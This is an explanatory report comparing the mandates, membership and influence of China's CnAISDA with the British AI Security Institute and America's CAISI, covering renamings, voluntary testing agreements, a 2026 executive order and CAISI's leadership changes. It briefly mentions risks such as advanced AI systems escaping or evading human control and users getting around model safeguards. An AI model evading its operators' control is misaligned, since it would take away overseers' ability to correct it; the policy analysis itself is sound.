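# Chinese AI safety institutes compared with those of Britain and the United States: mandate, membership and influence on frontier policy

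## What AI safety institutes are and how the British, American and Chinese ones began

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence models for serious risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China introduced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The British and American institutes are government offices whose own staff test models. CnAISDA is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and it mainly represents China in talks abroad.

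The institutes focus on frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the summit where the first institutes appeared, defines them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model that qualified in 2023 has long since ceased to do so. The declaration also covers narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities.

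AI safety institutes were first created to address catastrophic risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace based on dozens of interviews, uses the term for harms with far-reaching consequences for society. Its examples are AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and advanced systems that escape human control. Some institutes instead give priority to more immediate harms, such as bias, breaches of privacy or AI-generated images of child abuse.

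An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In its early evaluations, the British institute tested whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or take long sequences of actions on their own in ways that people might struggle to control. It also tested how easily users could get around the models' safeguards.

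*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes what the earliest institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, had in common. All three concentrate on the safety of advanced AI and leave the rest of AI policy to other departments. They are government bodies with technical specialists at their core. None has regulatory powers, unlike the European Union's AI Office, which regulates the whole European market and also does some of an institute's work. Araujo and colleagues think government status probably still helped the institutes, because a company that refuses voluntary access to its models may be compelled to grant it later.

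The pattern is based on few cases. When the study came out in October 2024, only Britain had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese one had said it would do no research and development of its own. The "first wave" was largely a British design that two other governments had begun to copy.

### The Bletchley summit

That design began with the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its efforts on the most advanced models. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which it presented at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the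 Department of Commerce.

Britain had made the risks of the most capable models the main subject of the summit and had invited China over considerable opposition. China sent a delegation of academics under a vice minister of science and technology, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The delegation joined the meetings, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside Britain, the United States, the European Union and twenty-five other countries. The signatories acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on their safety. China did not launch its own safety institute until February 2025, fifteen months after the summit. Within four months of that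 launch, the British and American institutes had both changed their names.

### New names in London and Washington

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), linked the new name to weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the beginning.

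The record supports Hogarth on weapons and cyberattacks, since the institute was testing for both in 2024. The crime team was new, and the release's examples did not include loss of control, which had been part of the early evaluations. Kyle returned to that risk ten days later in a written statement to the House of Commons, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website on parliamentary business. Citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he told members that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AI Now, a research institute that is often critical of the AI industry, was concerned instead about the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took this as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI, which carry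 their own dangers.

The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that Lutnick was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In 2024 the institute had planned to work on "both near and long-term AI safety challenges". In its new task list, the department directs the center to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a phrase that largely excludes dangers nobody has yet observed. The center was also to assess adversaries' AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

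Carvao (2025) read the new name as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation to innovation, speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission. Each describes part of the change. The center stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary testing of models for dangerous capabilities. This had been far from certain in early 2025, after the institute's founding director resigned and Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. But the testing now also had to serve American competitiveness.

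The center now has a third name. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. By early November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its mandate did not change. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches that of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new terms are not used consistently. The same page still carries news of a "CAISI" assessment, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some federal agencies continued to say "AI".

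### How China came to have a counterpart

Singer and colleagues found that some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control, but the regulations that followed dealt mostly with what algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots might show the Chinese public.

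Chinese scientists first made their concern widely visible abroad. In May 2023 Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, who later played a large part in the search for a Chinese institute. In October several of China's most prominent AI scientists joined Western colleagues in an open letter from Oxford, which called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled frontier development from posing unacceptable risks. They all signed as individuals, but the statements put them in regular contact with the foreign researchers and officials around the Bletchley process, and the new British and American institutes gave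 them a model to argue for at home.

The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. Max Tegmark, a physicist based in America, raised it on a panel about AI safety, and several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic.

A month later the Communist Party gave AI safety its most authoritative endorsement yet. The Third Plenum, a meeting at which the leadership sets out its economic and social programme for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision did not specify which risks the goal covered. It listed the goal alongside public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, while the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations".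 An official from Jiangsu province then wrote about the goal in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the controllability of large general-purpose models. The plenum promised a supervision system, not a testing institute, but some in the field took the decision as a sign that the top leadership might care about frontier risks.

Several groups now sought to become China's AISI. A Shanghai body whose name resembled a safety institute's had started in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a municipal organisation under Zeng, followed in September. Websites purporting to represent a national institute also appeared. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and no Chinese-language website. They also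 doubted that the projects on its English site went beyond what the participating institutions would have done anyway.

In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough analogue of an AISI. This is the literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name. DigiChina also traced an anonymous website with the same Chinese name back to that month. Somebody had evidently chosen the name, and probably the idea of a network, about five months before the launch, though experts in Beijing were still remarking in early November that China had announced nothing. Later in November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting, and China was not a member.

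CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, scheduled for 11 February. The summit's official list of side events described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Two of the association's eight member institutions hosted the event: Tsinghua University, through its Institute for AI International Governance, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented CnAISDA to English-speaking readers in the *South China Morning Post* as China's version of an AISI. Neither Beijing-AISI nor its Shanghai rival was on the list of members, although Zeng's Institute of Automation was.

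Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, and that concern about catastrophic risk motivated the experts more than the leaders. The circumstances of the launch fit that reading. The founders unveiled the association abroad, with a website only in English, three months after the other institutes had met without a Chinese member. However, the experts who built it had been warning of catastrophe for years before there was any place in such discussions to gain, and some of them had also given those warnings to Chinese audiences.

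### Two names and one network

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and replaces "Network" with another word.

"Development and safety" is the usual order in Chinese politics. Balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core themes, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI called for equal emphasis on the two. The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security", so a phrase that foreigners associate with runaway AI also makes a Chinese official think of national security and cybersecurity. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English name may put safety first for foreign audiences, while the Chinese one keeps development as the primary aim at home. The document that CnAISDA handed out in Paris, which they reprint in both languages,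 gives this some support. In the Chinese text, countries are willing to cooperate on "AI development and safety governance", but the corresponding English sentence has only "AI safety and governance".

The last word of the Chinese name, 网络 (*wǎngluò*), is the ordinary term for a network, whereas a membership association would normally be a 协会 (*xiéhuì*). The choice of "Association" in English looks deliberate, because the Paris document also uses "associations" where the Chinese has "safety research networks" in a general passage about other countries' institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, one likely reason is to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Fu's article nevertheless used "Network", and for a while it seemed that the English name might change, but it has not. In July 2026 Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance still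 wrote "Association" in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), though it described the body as "a collaborative network".

A writer for the newsletter Geopolitechs who attended events at the Paris summit was unimpressed by CnAISDA, describing it as a loose network without a secretariat. To the writer, this form suggested that no institution led the field in China and that the government had not yet made up its mind. Singer and colleagues see the network form as an advantage because it spared the government from picking a winner. Given the contest of 2024, both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

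Canada, France and India have also spread the work of an AISI over several existing organisations. All three announced their networks before the Paris summit, by which time ten jurisdictions had an institute of some kind. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* groups CnAISDA with the Canadian institute and INESIA, the French one. China followed this newer structure, but its subject matter stayed closer to Bletchley's. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, whereas CnAISDA, in its Paris document, called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version of that sentence also calls for early warning, but does not mention thresholds.

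## What each institute may do and which part of government stands behind it

None of UK AISI, CAISI and CnAISDA can make a company hand over a model or keep one off the market. Otherwise, the British and American bodies are much more like each other than like the Chinese one.

| Function | UK AISI | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Own staff test frontier models, before release if the developer agrees | Own staff test American models under voluntary agreements, and Chinese models that anyone can download | No testing by the network; several members test models under their own names |
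| Research | Own research on AI safety | Research on measuring risk, some of it jointly with companies | No research team of its own |
| Standards and guidance | Develops testing methods that others may adopt | Drafts guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards | Proposes cooperation between standards bodies |
| Advice to government | Informs ministers but does not decide regulation | Makes recommendations to other agencies | Advises through its leading experts and members |
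| Representation abroad | Works with foreign institutes | Represents American interests and opposes foreign rules it considers burdensome | Main function |
| Power to compel developers | None | None | None |

A developer's consent matters most for models it has not yet released. CAISI needed no agreement with the Chinese company DeepSeek to evaluate its models, because anyone can download them. The British and American institutes also research safety cases, which are a developer's structured arguments that its system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

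### Britain's institute

The British government originally gave its institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on their safety, and to pass information between policymakers, companies, researchers and other governments. CnAISDA's founders seem to have had this model in mind. Their Paris document described the work of safety institutes abroad as "evaluation, research, and standard setting", which Singer and colleagues see as largely parallel to the British functions. The parallel is loosest on standards, because UK AISI can develop methods and persuade others to use them, but writing formal standards was not among its original jobs.

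In 2025 the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose secretary of state, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name. The department and the institute jointly published that year's International AI Safety Report. The department employs the testers and also leads on technology policy, so a worrying test result can quickly reach a minister who could propose a law.

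The institute has no such law behind it. It sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Araujo and colleagues counted the prospect of later compulsion as an advantage of government status, but that prospect matters only if companies expect Parliament to act. Most leading developers are American, so a British law could set conditions for selling their models in Britain but could hardly stop them from releasing the models elsewhere first. The institute's newer partnerships with the Home Office and the defence science laboratory bring it closer to departments with strong powers, but do not give it any right of inspection.

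### CAISI and its voluntary agreements

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, develops measurements and standards that companies mostly adopt by choice, and CAISI works the same way. According to a summary by SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that the center would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Its other tasks include writing guidelines with the rest of NIST on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and signing voluntary agreements with developers and companies that evaluate models. The department assigned it unclassified evaluations, a limit that became important a year later, when President Trump ordered a classified process and put other agencies in charge.

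The agreements are the center's only route to models that American companies have not yet released. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, under the Biden administration. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. Officials had renegotiated them to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. CAISI could therefore redirect its testing to the new administration's priorities without going to Congress. But because the agreements are informal, the center has little recourse if a company stops cooperating.

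Axios described the new agreements as part of a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. They came a day after reports that the administration was considering an order on cybersecurity and some form of advance clearance for new models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 analysis written with the upcoming US-China talks on AI in mind, says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government. It also stresses that the center is "not a licensing body".

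CAISI has a different kind of agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. It is a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows the government and a private company to do research together. The two announced it in February 2025 and released its first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions are realistic and their answers could be used for good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein. They measure how much a model helps a user and where its safeguards fall short. The government chose the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that governments need their own tests because models learn to do well on widely available ones, so the partners kept the questions private. He also said that interpreting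 the results and making policy were up to the government, although CAISI itself has no authority to make that policy.

The center continues to write guidance. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comments, due by 22 February, on a draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do, for instance when a novice tries to make a dangerous chemical. Agreed methods for measuring uplift could influence what developers test for, but the guidance will not oblige them to test.

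All of this depends on decisions by the executive branch, which has already renamed the center twice. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a similar center by statute.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 created what Asia Society's analysts regard as the first American framework for classified evaluation of frontier models on national security grounds. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing.

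Much of the order concerns the defence of computer systems. For example, it requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and repairing software flaws. Section 3 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the process for frontier models. The Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) are jointly responsible for this process and have 60 days to do the work.

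Their first task is a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests and reference scores for a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. They must also determine how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.

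The departments must then design a voluntary framework under which a company building a powerful model can ask the government whether the model meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together. The partners receive the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

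The order provides for up to 30 days of government access before the trusted partners receive a model. The public may have to wait longer, although descriptions of the order often shorten this to 30 days of access before release. Participation is voluntary throughout, so a company that offers the government three days, or none, is still within the framework. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

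CAISI does not appear in the order by name. The three lead departments must consult the secretary of commerce, through the director of NIST, when they build the process, but the officials whom the NSA director consults about which models count as covered include nobody from Commerce. Asia Society's analysts describe the benchmark as the work of national security agencies "in coordination with CAISI", which is a generous reading of the text. In practice the center may do more than the text requires. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that CAISI had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

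The definition of a covered model is also limited to cyber capabilities. It excludes a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that had learned to evade its operators' control, unless the model was also good at hacking. CAISI's task list includes biological and chemical weapons, and its agreements with developers remain in place alongside the new framework. The American government therefore has two voluntary channels for seeing a model before release, an unclassified one that covers several kinds of risk and a classified one that covers cyber operations.

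It is hard for outsiders to judge how the two channels fit together because the government has kept the rules of the second secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had still not published it. One reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, Asia Society's analysts point out, is that a published threshold could reveal what the government knows about offensive and defensive cyber operations. They also expect resistance from companies uncomfortable with classified testing, and from people who see any review, even a voluntary one, as the beginning of a licensing system.

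The order's ban on mandatory clearance applies only to section 3, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The administration used one such power in the same month when, according to Asia Society's analysts, it relied on export control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5. Officials were concerned that users could get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, as reporter Amrith Ramkumar explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Anthropic switched the model off. Ramkumar called this the first known case in which the government had in effect told a leading AI company that a model was unsafe for the public and had to be shut down.

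The United States can force a model off the market, at least when officials are willing to stretch export law. CAISI does not have this power. The export control side of the Commerce Department is responsible for the rules, and the directive came from the White House.

### CAISI's leadership, its silence and its move towards the White House

CAISI lost two leaders during the same months. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Asia Society, this was because Burns had worked as a researcher at Anthropic, which had been in dispute with the Department of War and with David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall had resigned after three months and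 that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in. Raman was still acting head in early November.

The center also stopped reporting on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a *Wall Street Journal* story of 9 June. Citing unnamed sources, the *Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order. No official has published such an instruction, but the center's behaviour is consistent with one. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had ceased, and in November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center had stopped publishing its research. The draft guidance on uplift and the chemistry benchmark still came out that autumn, so the pause seems to apply to evaluations of particular models rather than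 to everything the center writes.

In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the reported pause. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had shown American businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He supported a role for the NSA and asked the administration to let the two bodies work together and publish what they could. His request was modest, and secrecy is only a partial reason to refuse it. A classified cyber benchmark may well need protection, but CAISI's reports came from unclassified testing.

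Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is less clear, because the sentence about the director's "determination" follows a passage on both the threshold and the sharing of results, and could refer to either or both. If Budd is right, an intelligence agency decides how much outside researchers learn from the new process.

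He addressed the letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and sent Lutnick only a copy. He probably guessed correctly who was in charge. In October Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, to manage CAISI with him. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

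The Associated Press confirmed part of this in November, when two former officials told it that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the second will be easier to see, because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened an evaluation that the center never publishes.

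At the end of November 2026, CAISI was still formally part of NIST. Its acting director also ran NIST, and its senior staff answered partly to the White House. Trump had made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI. In September Trump had asked leading companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and to undertake "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained who would check that they did.

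### CnAISDA's six proposals and its unnamed sponsor

The nearest thing CnAISDA has to a published mandate is its Paris document, which, in the version that Singer and colleagues reprint, contains six proposals:

1. A global governance framework with the United Nations as the central forum, in which AI safety institutes lead discussion of common risks and share good practice. The international community should know about the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
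2. Cooperation against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
3. Scientific agreement on risks and red lines, early warning of potentially catastrophic systems, and more investment in safety research.
4. Sharing of information on safety standards, regulation and technology between research institutions, companies and governments.
5. Joint work on technical safeguards, through international research networks, expert panels that identify and assess risks, and exchanges of tools.
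6. Help for countries that are still developing AI, including shared platforms for safety testing.

The proposals describe what the world should do and assign no task to CnAISDA. The document uses the language of an advocate: the association aims, supports, encourages, calls on and urges. The most ambitious part, on curbing dangerous models, would require real power over developers, but the document does not specify who would exercise it.

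The Chinese text is somewhat firmer than the English in two places. Under the Chinese wording, the international community should have the "means" (手段, *shǒuduàn*) to contain dangerous models, and the expert panel in the fifth proposal would do testing and evaluation (测试评估, *cèshì pínggū*), where the English has only "assessment". These small differences suggest that the founders saw testing as a proper subject for international work, even though their own association would not do any.

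It is also unclear whom the association speaks for when it makes these proposals. Fu Ying wrote that China had established it "with government support", and Singer and colleagues consider the leaders' claims of official backing credible, but could not establish which part of the government gave it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) have together shaped the country's AI rules, so each is a candidate. Singer and colleagues say the sponsor could also have been the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, which had recently taken a larger role in AI policy.

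The available evidence does not establish which ministry, if any, sponsors the association. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. One of its members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, sits under MIIT and had played only a minor role in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find it on the list, and suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among the safety specialists. Its membership gives MIIT a link to the association but falls short of sponsorship. A year later, Asia Society's analysts said the association had the backing of senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Tsinghua's Xue Lan, but they also named no ministry.

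CnAISDA's sponsor matters to foreign governments because it affects which officials the association's experts can reach. If the NDRC backs it, they can reach the people who plan China's computing infrastructure. If CAC does, they can reach the people who decide which chatbots may be released to the public. If the association has only the goodwill of several ministries, it may be able to explain Chinese policy very well but unable to make any commitments.

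### The Chinese bodies that do hold power

Power over AI in China lies with ministries, commissions and the security services. The map below follows Asia Society's account.

| Body | Its main authority | What this means for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online information, algorithms, data | Registers generative AI services and requires security assessments |
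| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy, technical standards | Influences standards, hardware and computing infrastructure |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment | Directs resources to data centres and coordinates between agencies |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing, cybercrime, network security | Enforces security rules on the networks of companies that deploy AI |
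| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence, state security | Handles AI risks that concern foreign intelligence or the security of the state |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding, innovation policy | Funds research and sometimes represents China at AI summits |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy | Leads international talks but cannot direct the domestic agencies |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade, export controls | Can restrict technology that crosses the border |

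CAC has the most direct power over developers, because Chinese companies must satisfy it to do business. Its filing and registration system is the main form of clearance for generative AI services, and developers of large foundation models must go through security assessments. Neither Britain nor the United States has given its institute comparable power.

Singer and colleagues found that the safety evaluations required by China's 2023 regulation on generative AI focus mainly on keeping politically sensitive content out of the answers. A model could pass a test for such content and still be very good at writing malware. CAC's position in the party helps explain this focus. Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The party commission above CAC includes Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, so a warning about AI sent through CAC could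 reach top leaders quickly.

The national cybersecurity standards committee and the country's computer emergency response centre have written a voluntary framework under CAC's guidance. Its 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The framework shows that the regulator has people who think about such risks, but it does not make testing for them part of the registration procedure.

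MIIT's strength is in technical standards and industrial policy. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees it, also influences computing infrastructure and the procurement rules for foreign AI chips. The NDRC's influence has grown as AI has become a matter of national planning. It coordinates work on chips and data centres and has taken part in cases where AI companies tried to restructure overseas, which gives it some control over whether technology and capital leave the country. But Asia Society's analysts think it is mainly concerned with infrastructure and industry, and do not regard it as a technical agency that could judge a model's safety.

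The two security ministries have their own cyber expertise. The Ministry of Public Security regulates companies' network security through a system that sorts networks into grades of protection, and it is paying more attention to weaknesses that AI introduces. The Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence risks. The armed forces follow commercial AI through separate channels and pass on what matters to them. Foreign delegations seldom meet any of these organisations and are more likely to meet the foreign ministry, which depends on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua, for its knowledge of AI and lacks the rank to direct the agencies that regulate AI.

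Asia Society's analysts call this system "fragmented by design". In their view, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders rather than placing it all under one chain of command. CnAISDA's structure is somewhat similar, with eight institutions and no designated leader.

### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society's analysts argue that the American and Chinese systems share an underlying defect they call the expertise-authority gap. The people who know how to test frontier models often have no regulatory or political power, and the officials who have that power lack the specialised capacity to evaluate the models. The analysts accept that distrust and rivalry remain the fundamental obstacles between the two countries, but argue that even when leaders want to cooperate, somebody must be able to define a dangerous capability, test for it and act on the result. They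 found no agency in either country that could do all three.

The argument fits the United States well. CAISI can test a model but cannot delay its release. The NSA now decides which models count as covered. It is very strong in cyber operations, but until recently it did not work regularly with the leading AI laboratories on how their models behave. The Fable 5 directive is the clearest example of authority without visible expertise. Officials brought about the shutdown of a major model, and hardly anything is public about the testing behind that decision. They may have had excellent technical advice, but they have not shown it, and CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing in the same month.

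The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, is a partial exception because it has both knowledge of the danger and access to the model, although it still has no say over release. Since April 2024 it has worked with the national laboratories to assess Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top secret setting. It has also helped the company develop a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers can now learn the method. The subject is narrow, and the government already had decades of nuclear expertise to draw on. The National Security Agency could perhaps play a similar role for cyber operations, but no agency has a comparable history with loss of control.

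The changes of autumn 2026 may bring the Americans who understand the tests closer to those who make decisions, if CAISI's senior officials work for Cairncross and Kratsios. But the center could lose some of the independence that makes its findings worth having. Asia Society's analysts, writing before the move became public, treated the center's lack of political standing as its main weakness. Its political exposure now looks like at least as serious a problem, because its heads have left every few months and its reports are on hold.

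The gap between expertise and regulatory power is different in China because the regulator is much stronger. CAC already requires developers to complete a procedure before offering a model to the public, as many American safety advocates want their own government to do. The government could add tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons to that procedure without creating a new regulator. Some of the expertise is also within the state, since the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a CnAISDA member that evaluates models, is affiliated with MIIT. But the procedure and the expertise belong to different organisations with different purposes, and no single body is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

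The Chinese evaluators may also know less about the models than their American counterparts do. CnAISDA appears to have good relations with Chinese developers, but Asia Society's analysts see no sign that government testers work as closely with company engineers as CAISI's do. They also doubt that China's technical institutes have the links to biosecurity and public security bodies that classified testing would require. Some of this cooperation may exist but not be visible from abroad. Singer and colleagues had already warned that the quality and nature of the Chinese evaluations were sometimes unclear, and the security ministries would have little reason to publicize theirs.

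The Asia Society analysis does not cover Britain, which fits its argument awkwardly. UK AISI's testers are civil servants in the department responsible for technology policy, so their findings can reach a minister in few steps, and the institute has had nothing like the turmoil CAISI went through in 2026. The organisational gap is therefore small in Britain, but the legal gap is wider than China's and possibly wider than America's. A Chinese official convinced that a model was dangerous could refuse to register the service, and American officials have found a way to use export law, but a British minister would have to begin by asking the company to act, however strong the test results.

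## Members, leaders, staff and money

CnAISDA has kept the eight members it started with. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance listed the same eight in July 2026 that DigiChina found on the association's website in February 2025. The state supervises all eight, but through different bodies.

| Member | What it is | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Takes part mainly through two institutes, one for AI policy and one for computer science | State university |
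| Peking University | Research university in Beijing | State university |
| Institute of Automation | Research institute where Zeng Yi works | Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Develops advanced AI and hosts a large annual conference | Government backing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Supports China's AI industry and pursues technical breakthroughs | Government backing |
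| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute that bears the given name of the computer scientist Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) | No ministry named |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank that also evaluates AI models | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Does research for the government and helps run industry bodies | MIIT |

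MIIT is the only ministry with its own research bodies in the network, and it has two. The Cyberspace Administration, which decides whether a chatbot can be released to the Chinese public, has none, and neither do the security ministries. No AI company is a member, although BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory build models. BAAI has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since March 2025.

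CCID's membership is the hardest to explain. Singer and colleagues found that it had joined some unofficial dialogues on the digital economy but had little connection to AI. It works mainly on industry and describes itself as the lead coordinator of more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Another arm provides testing for the military industry and helps turn joint military and civilian innovations into products.

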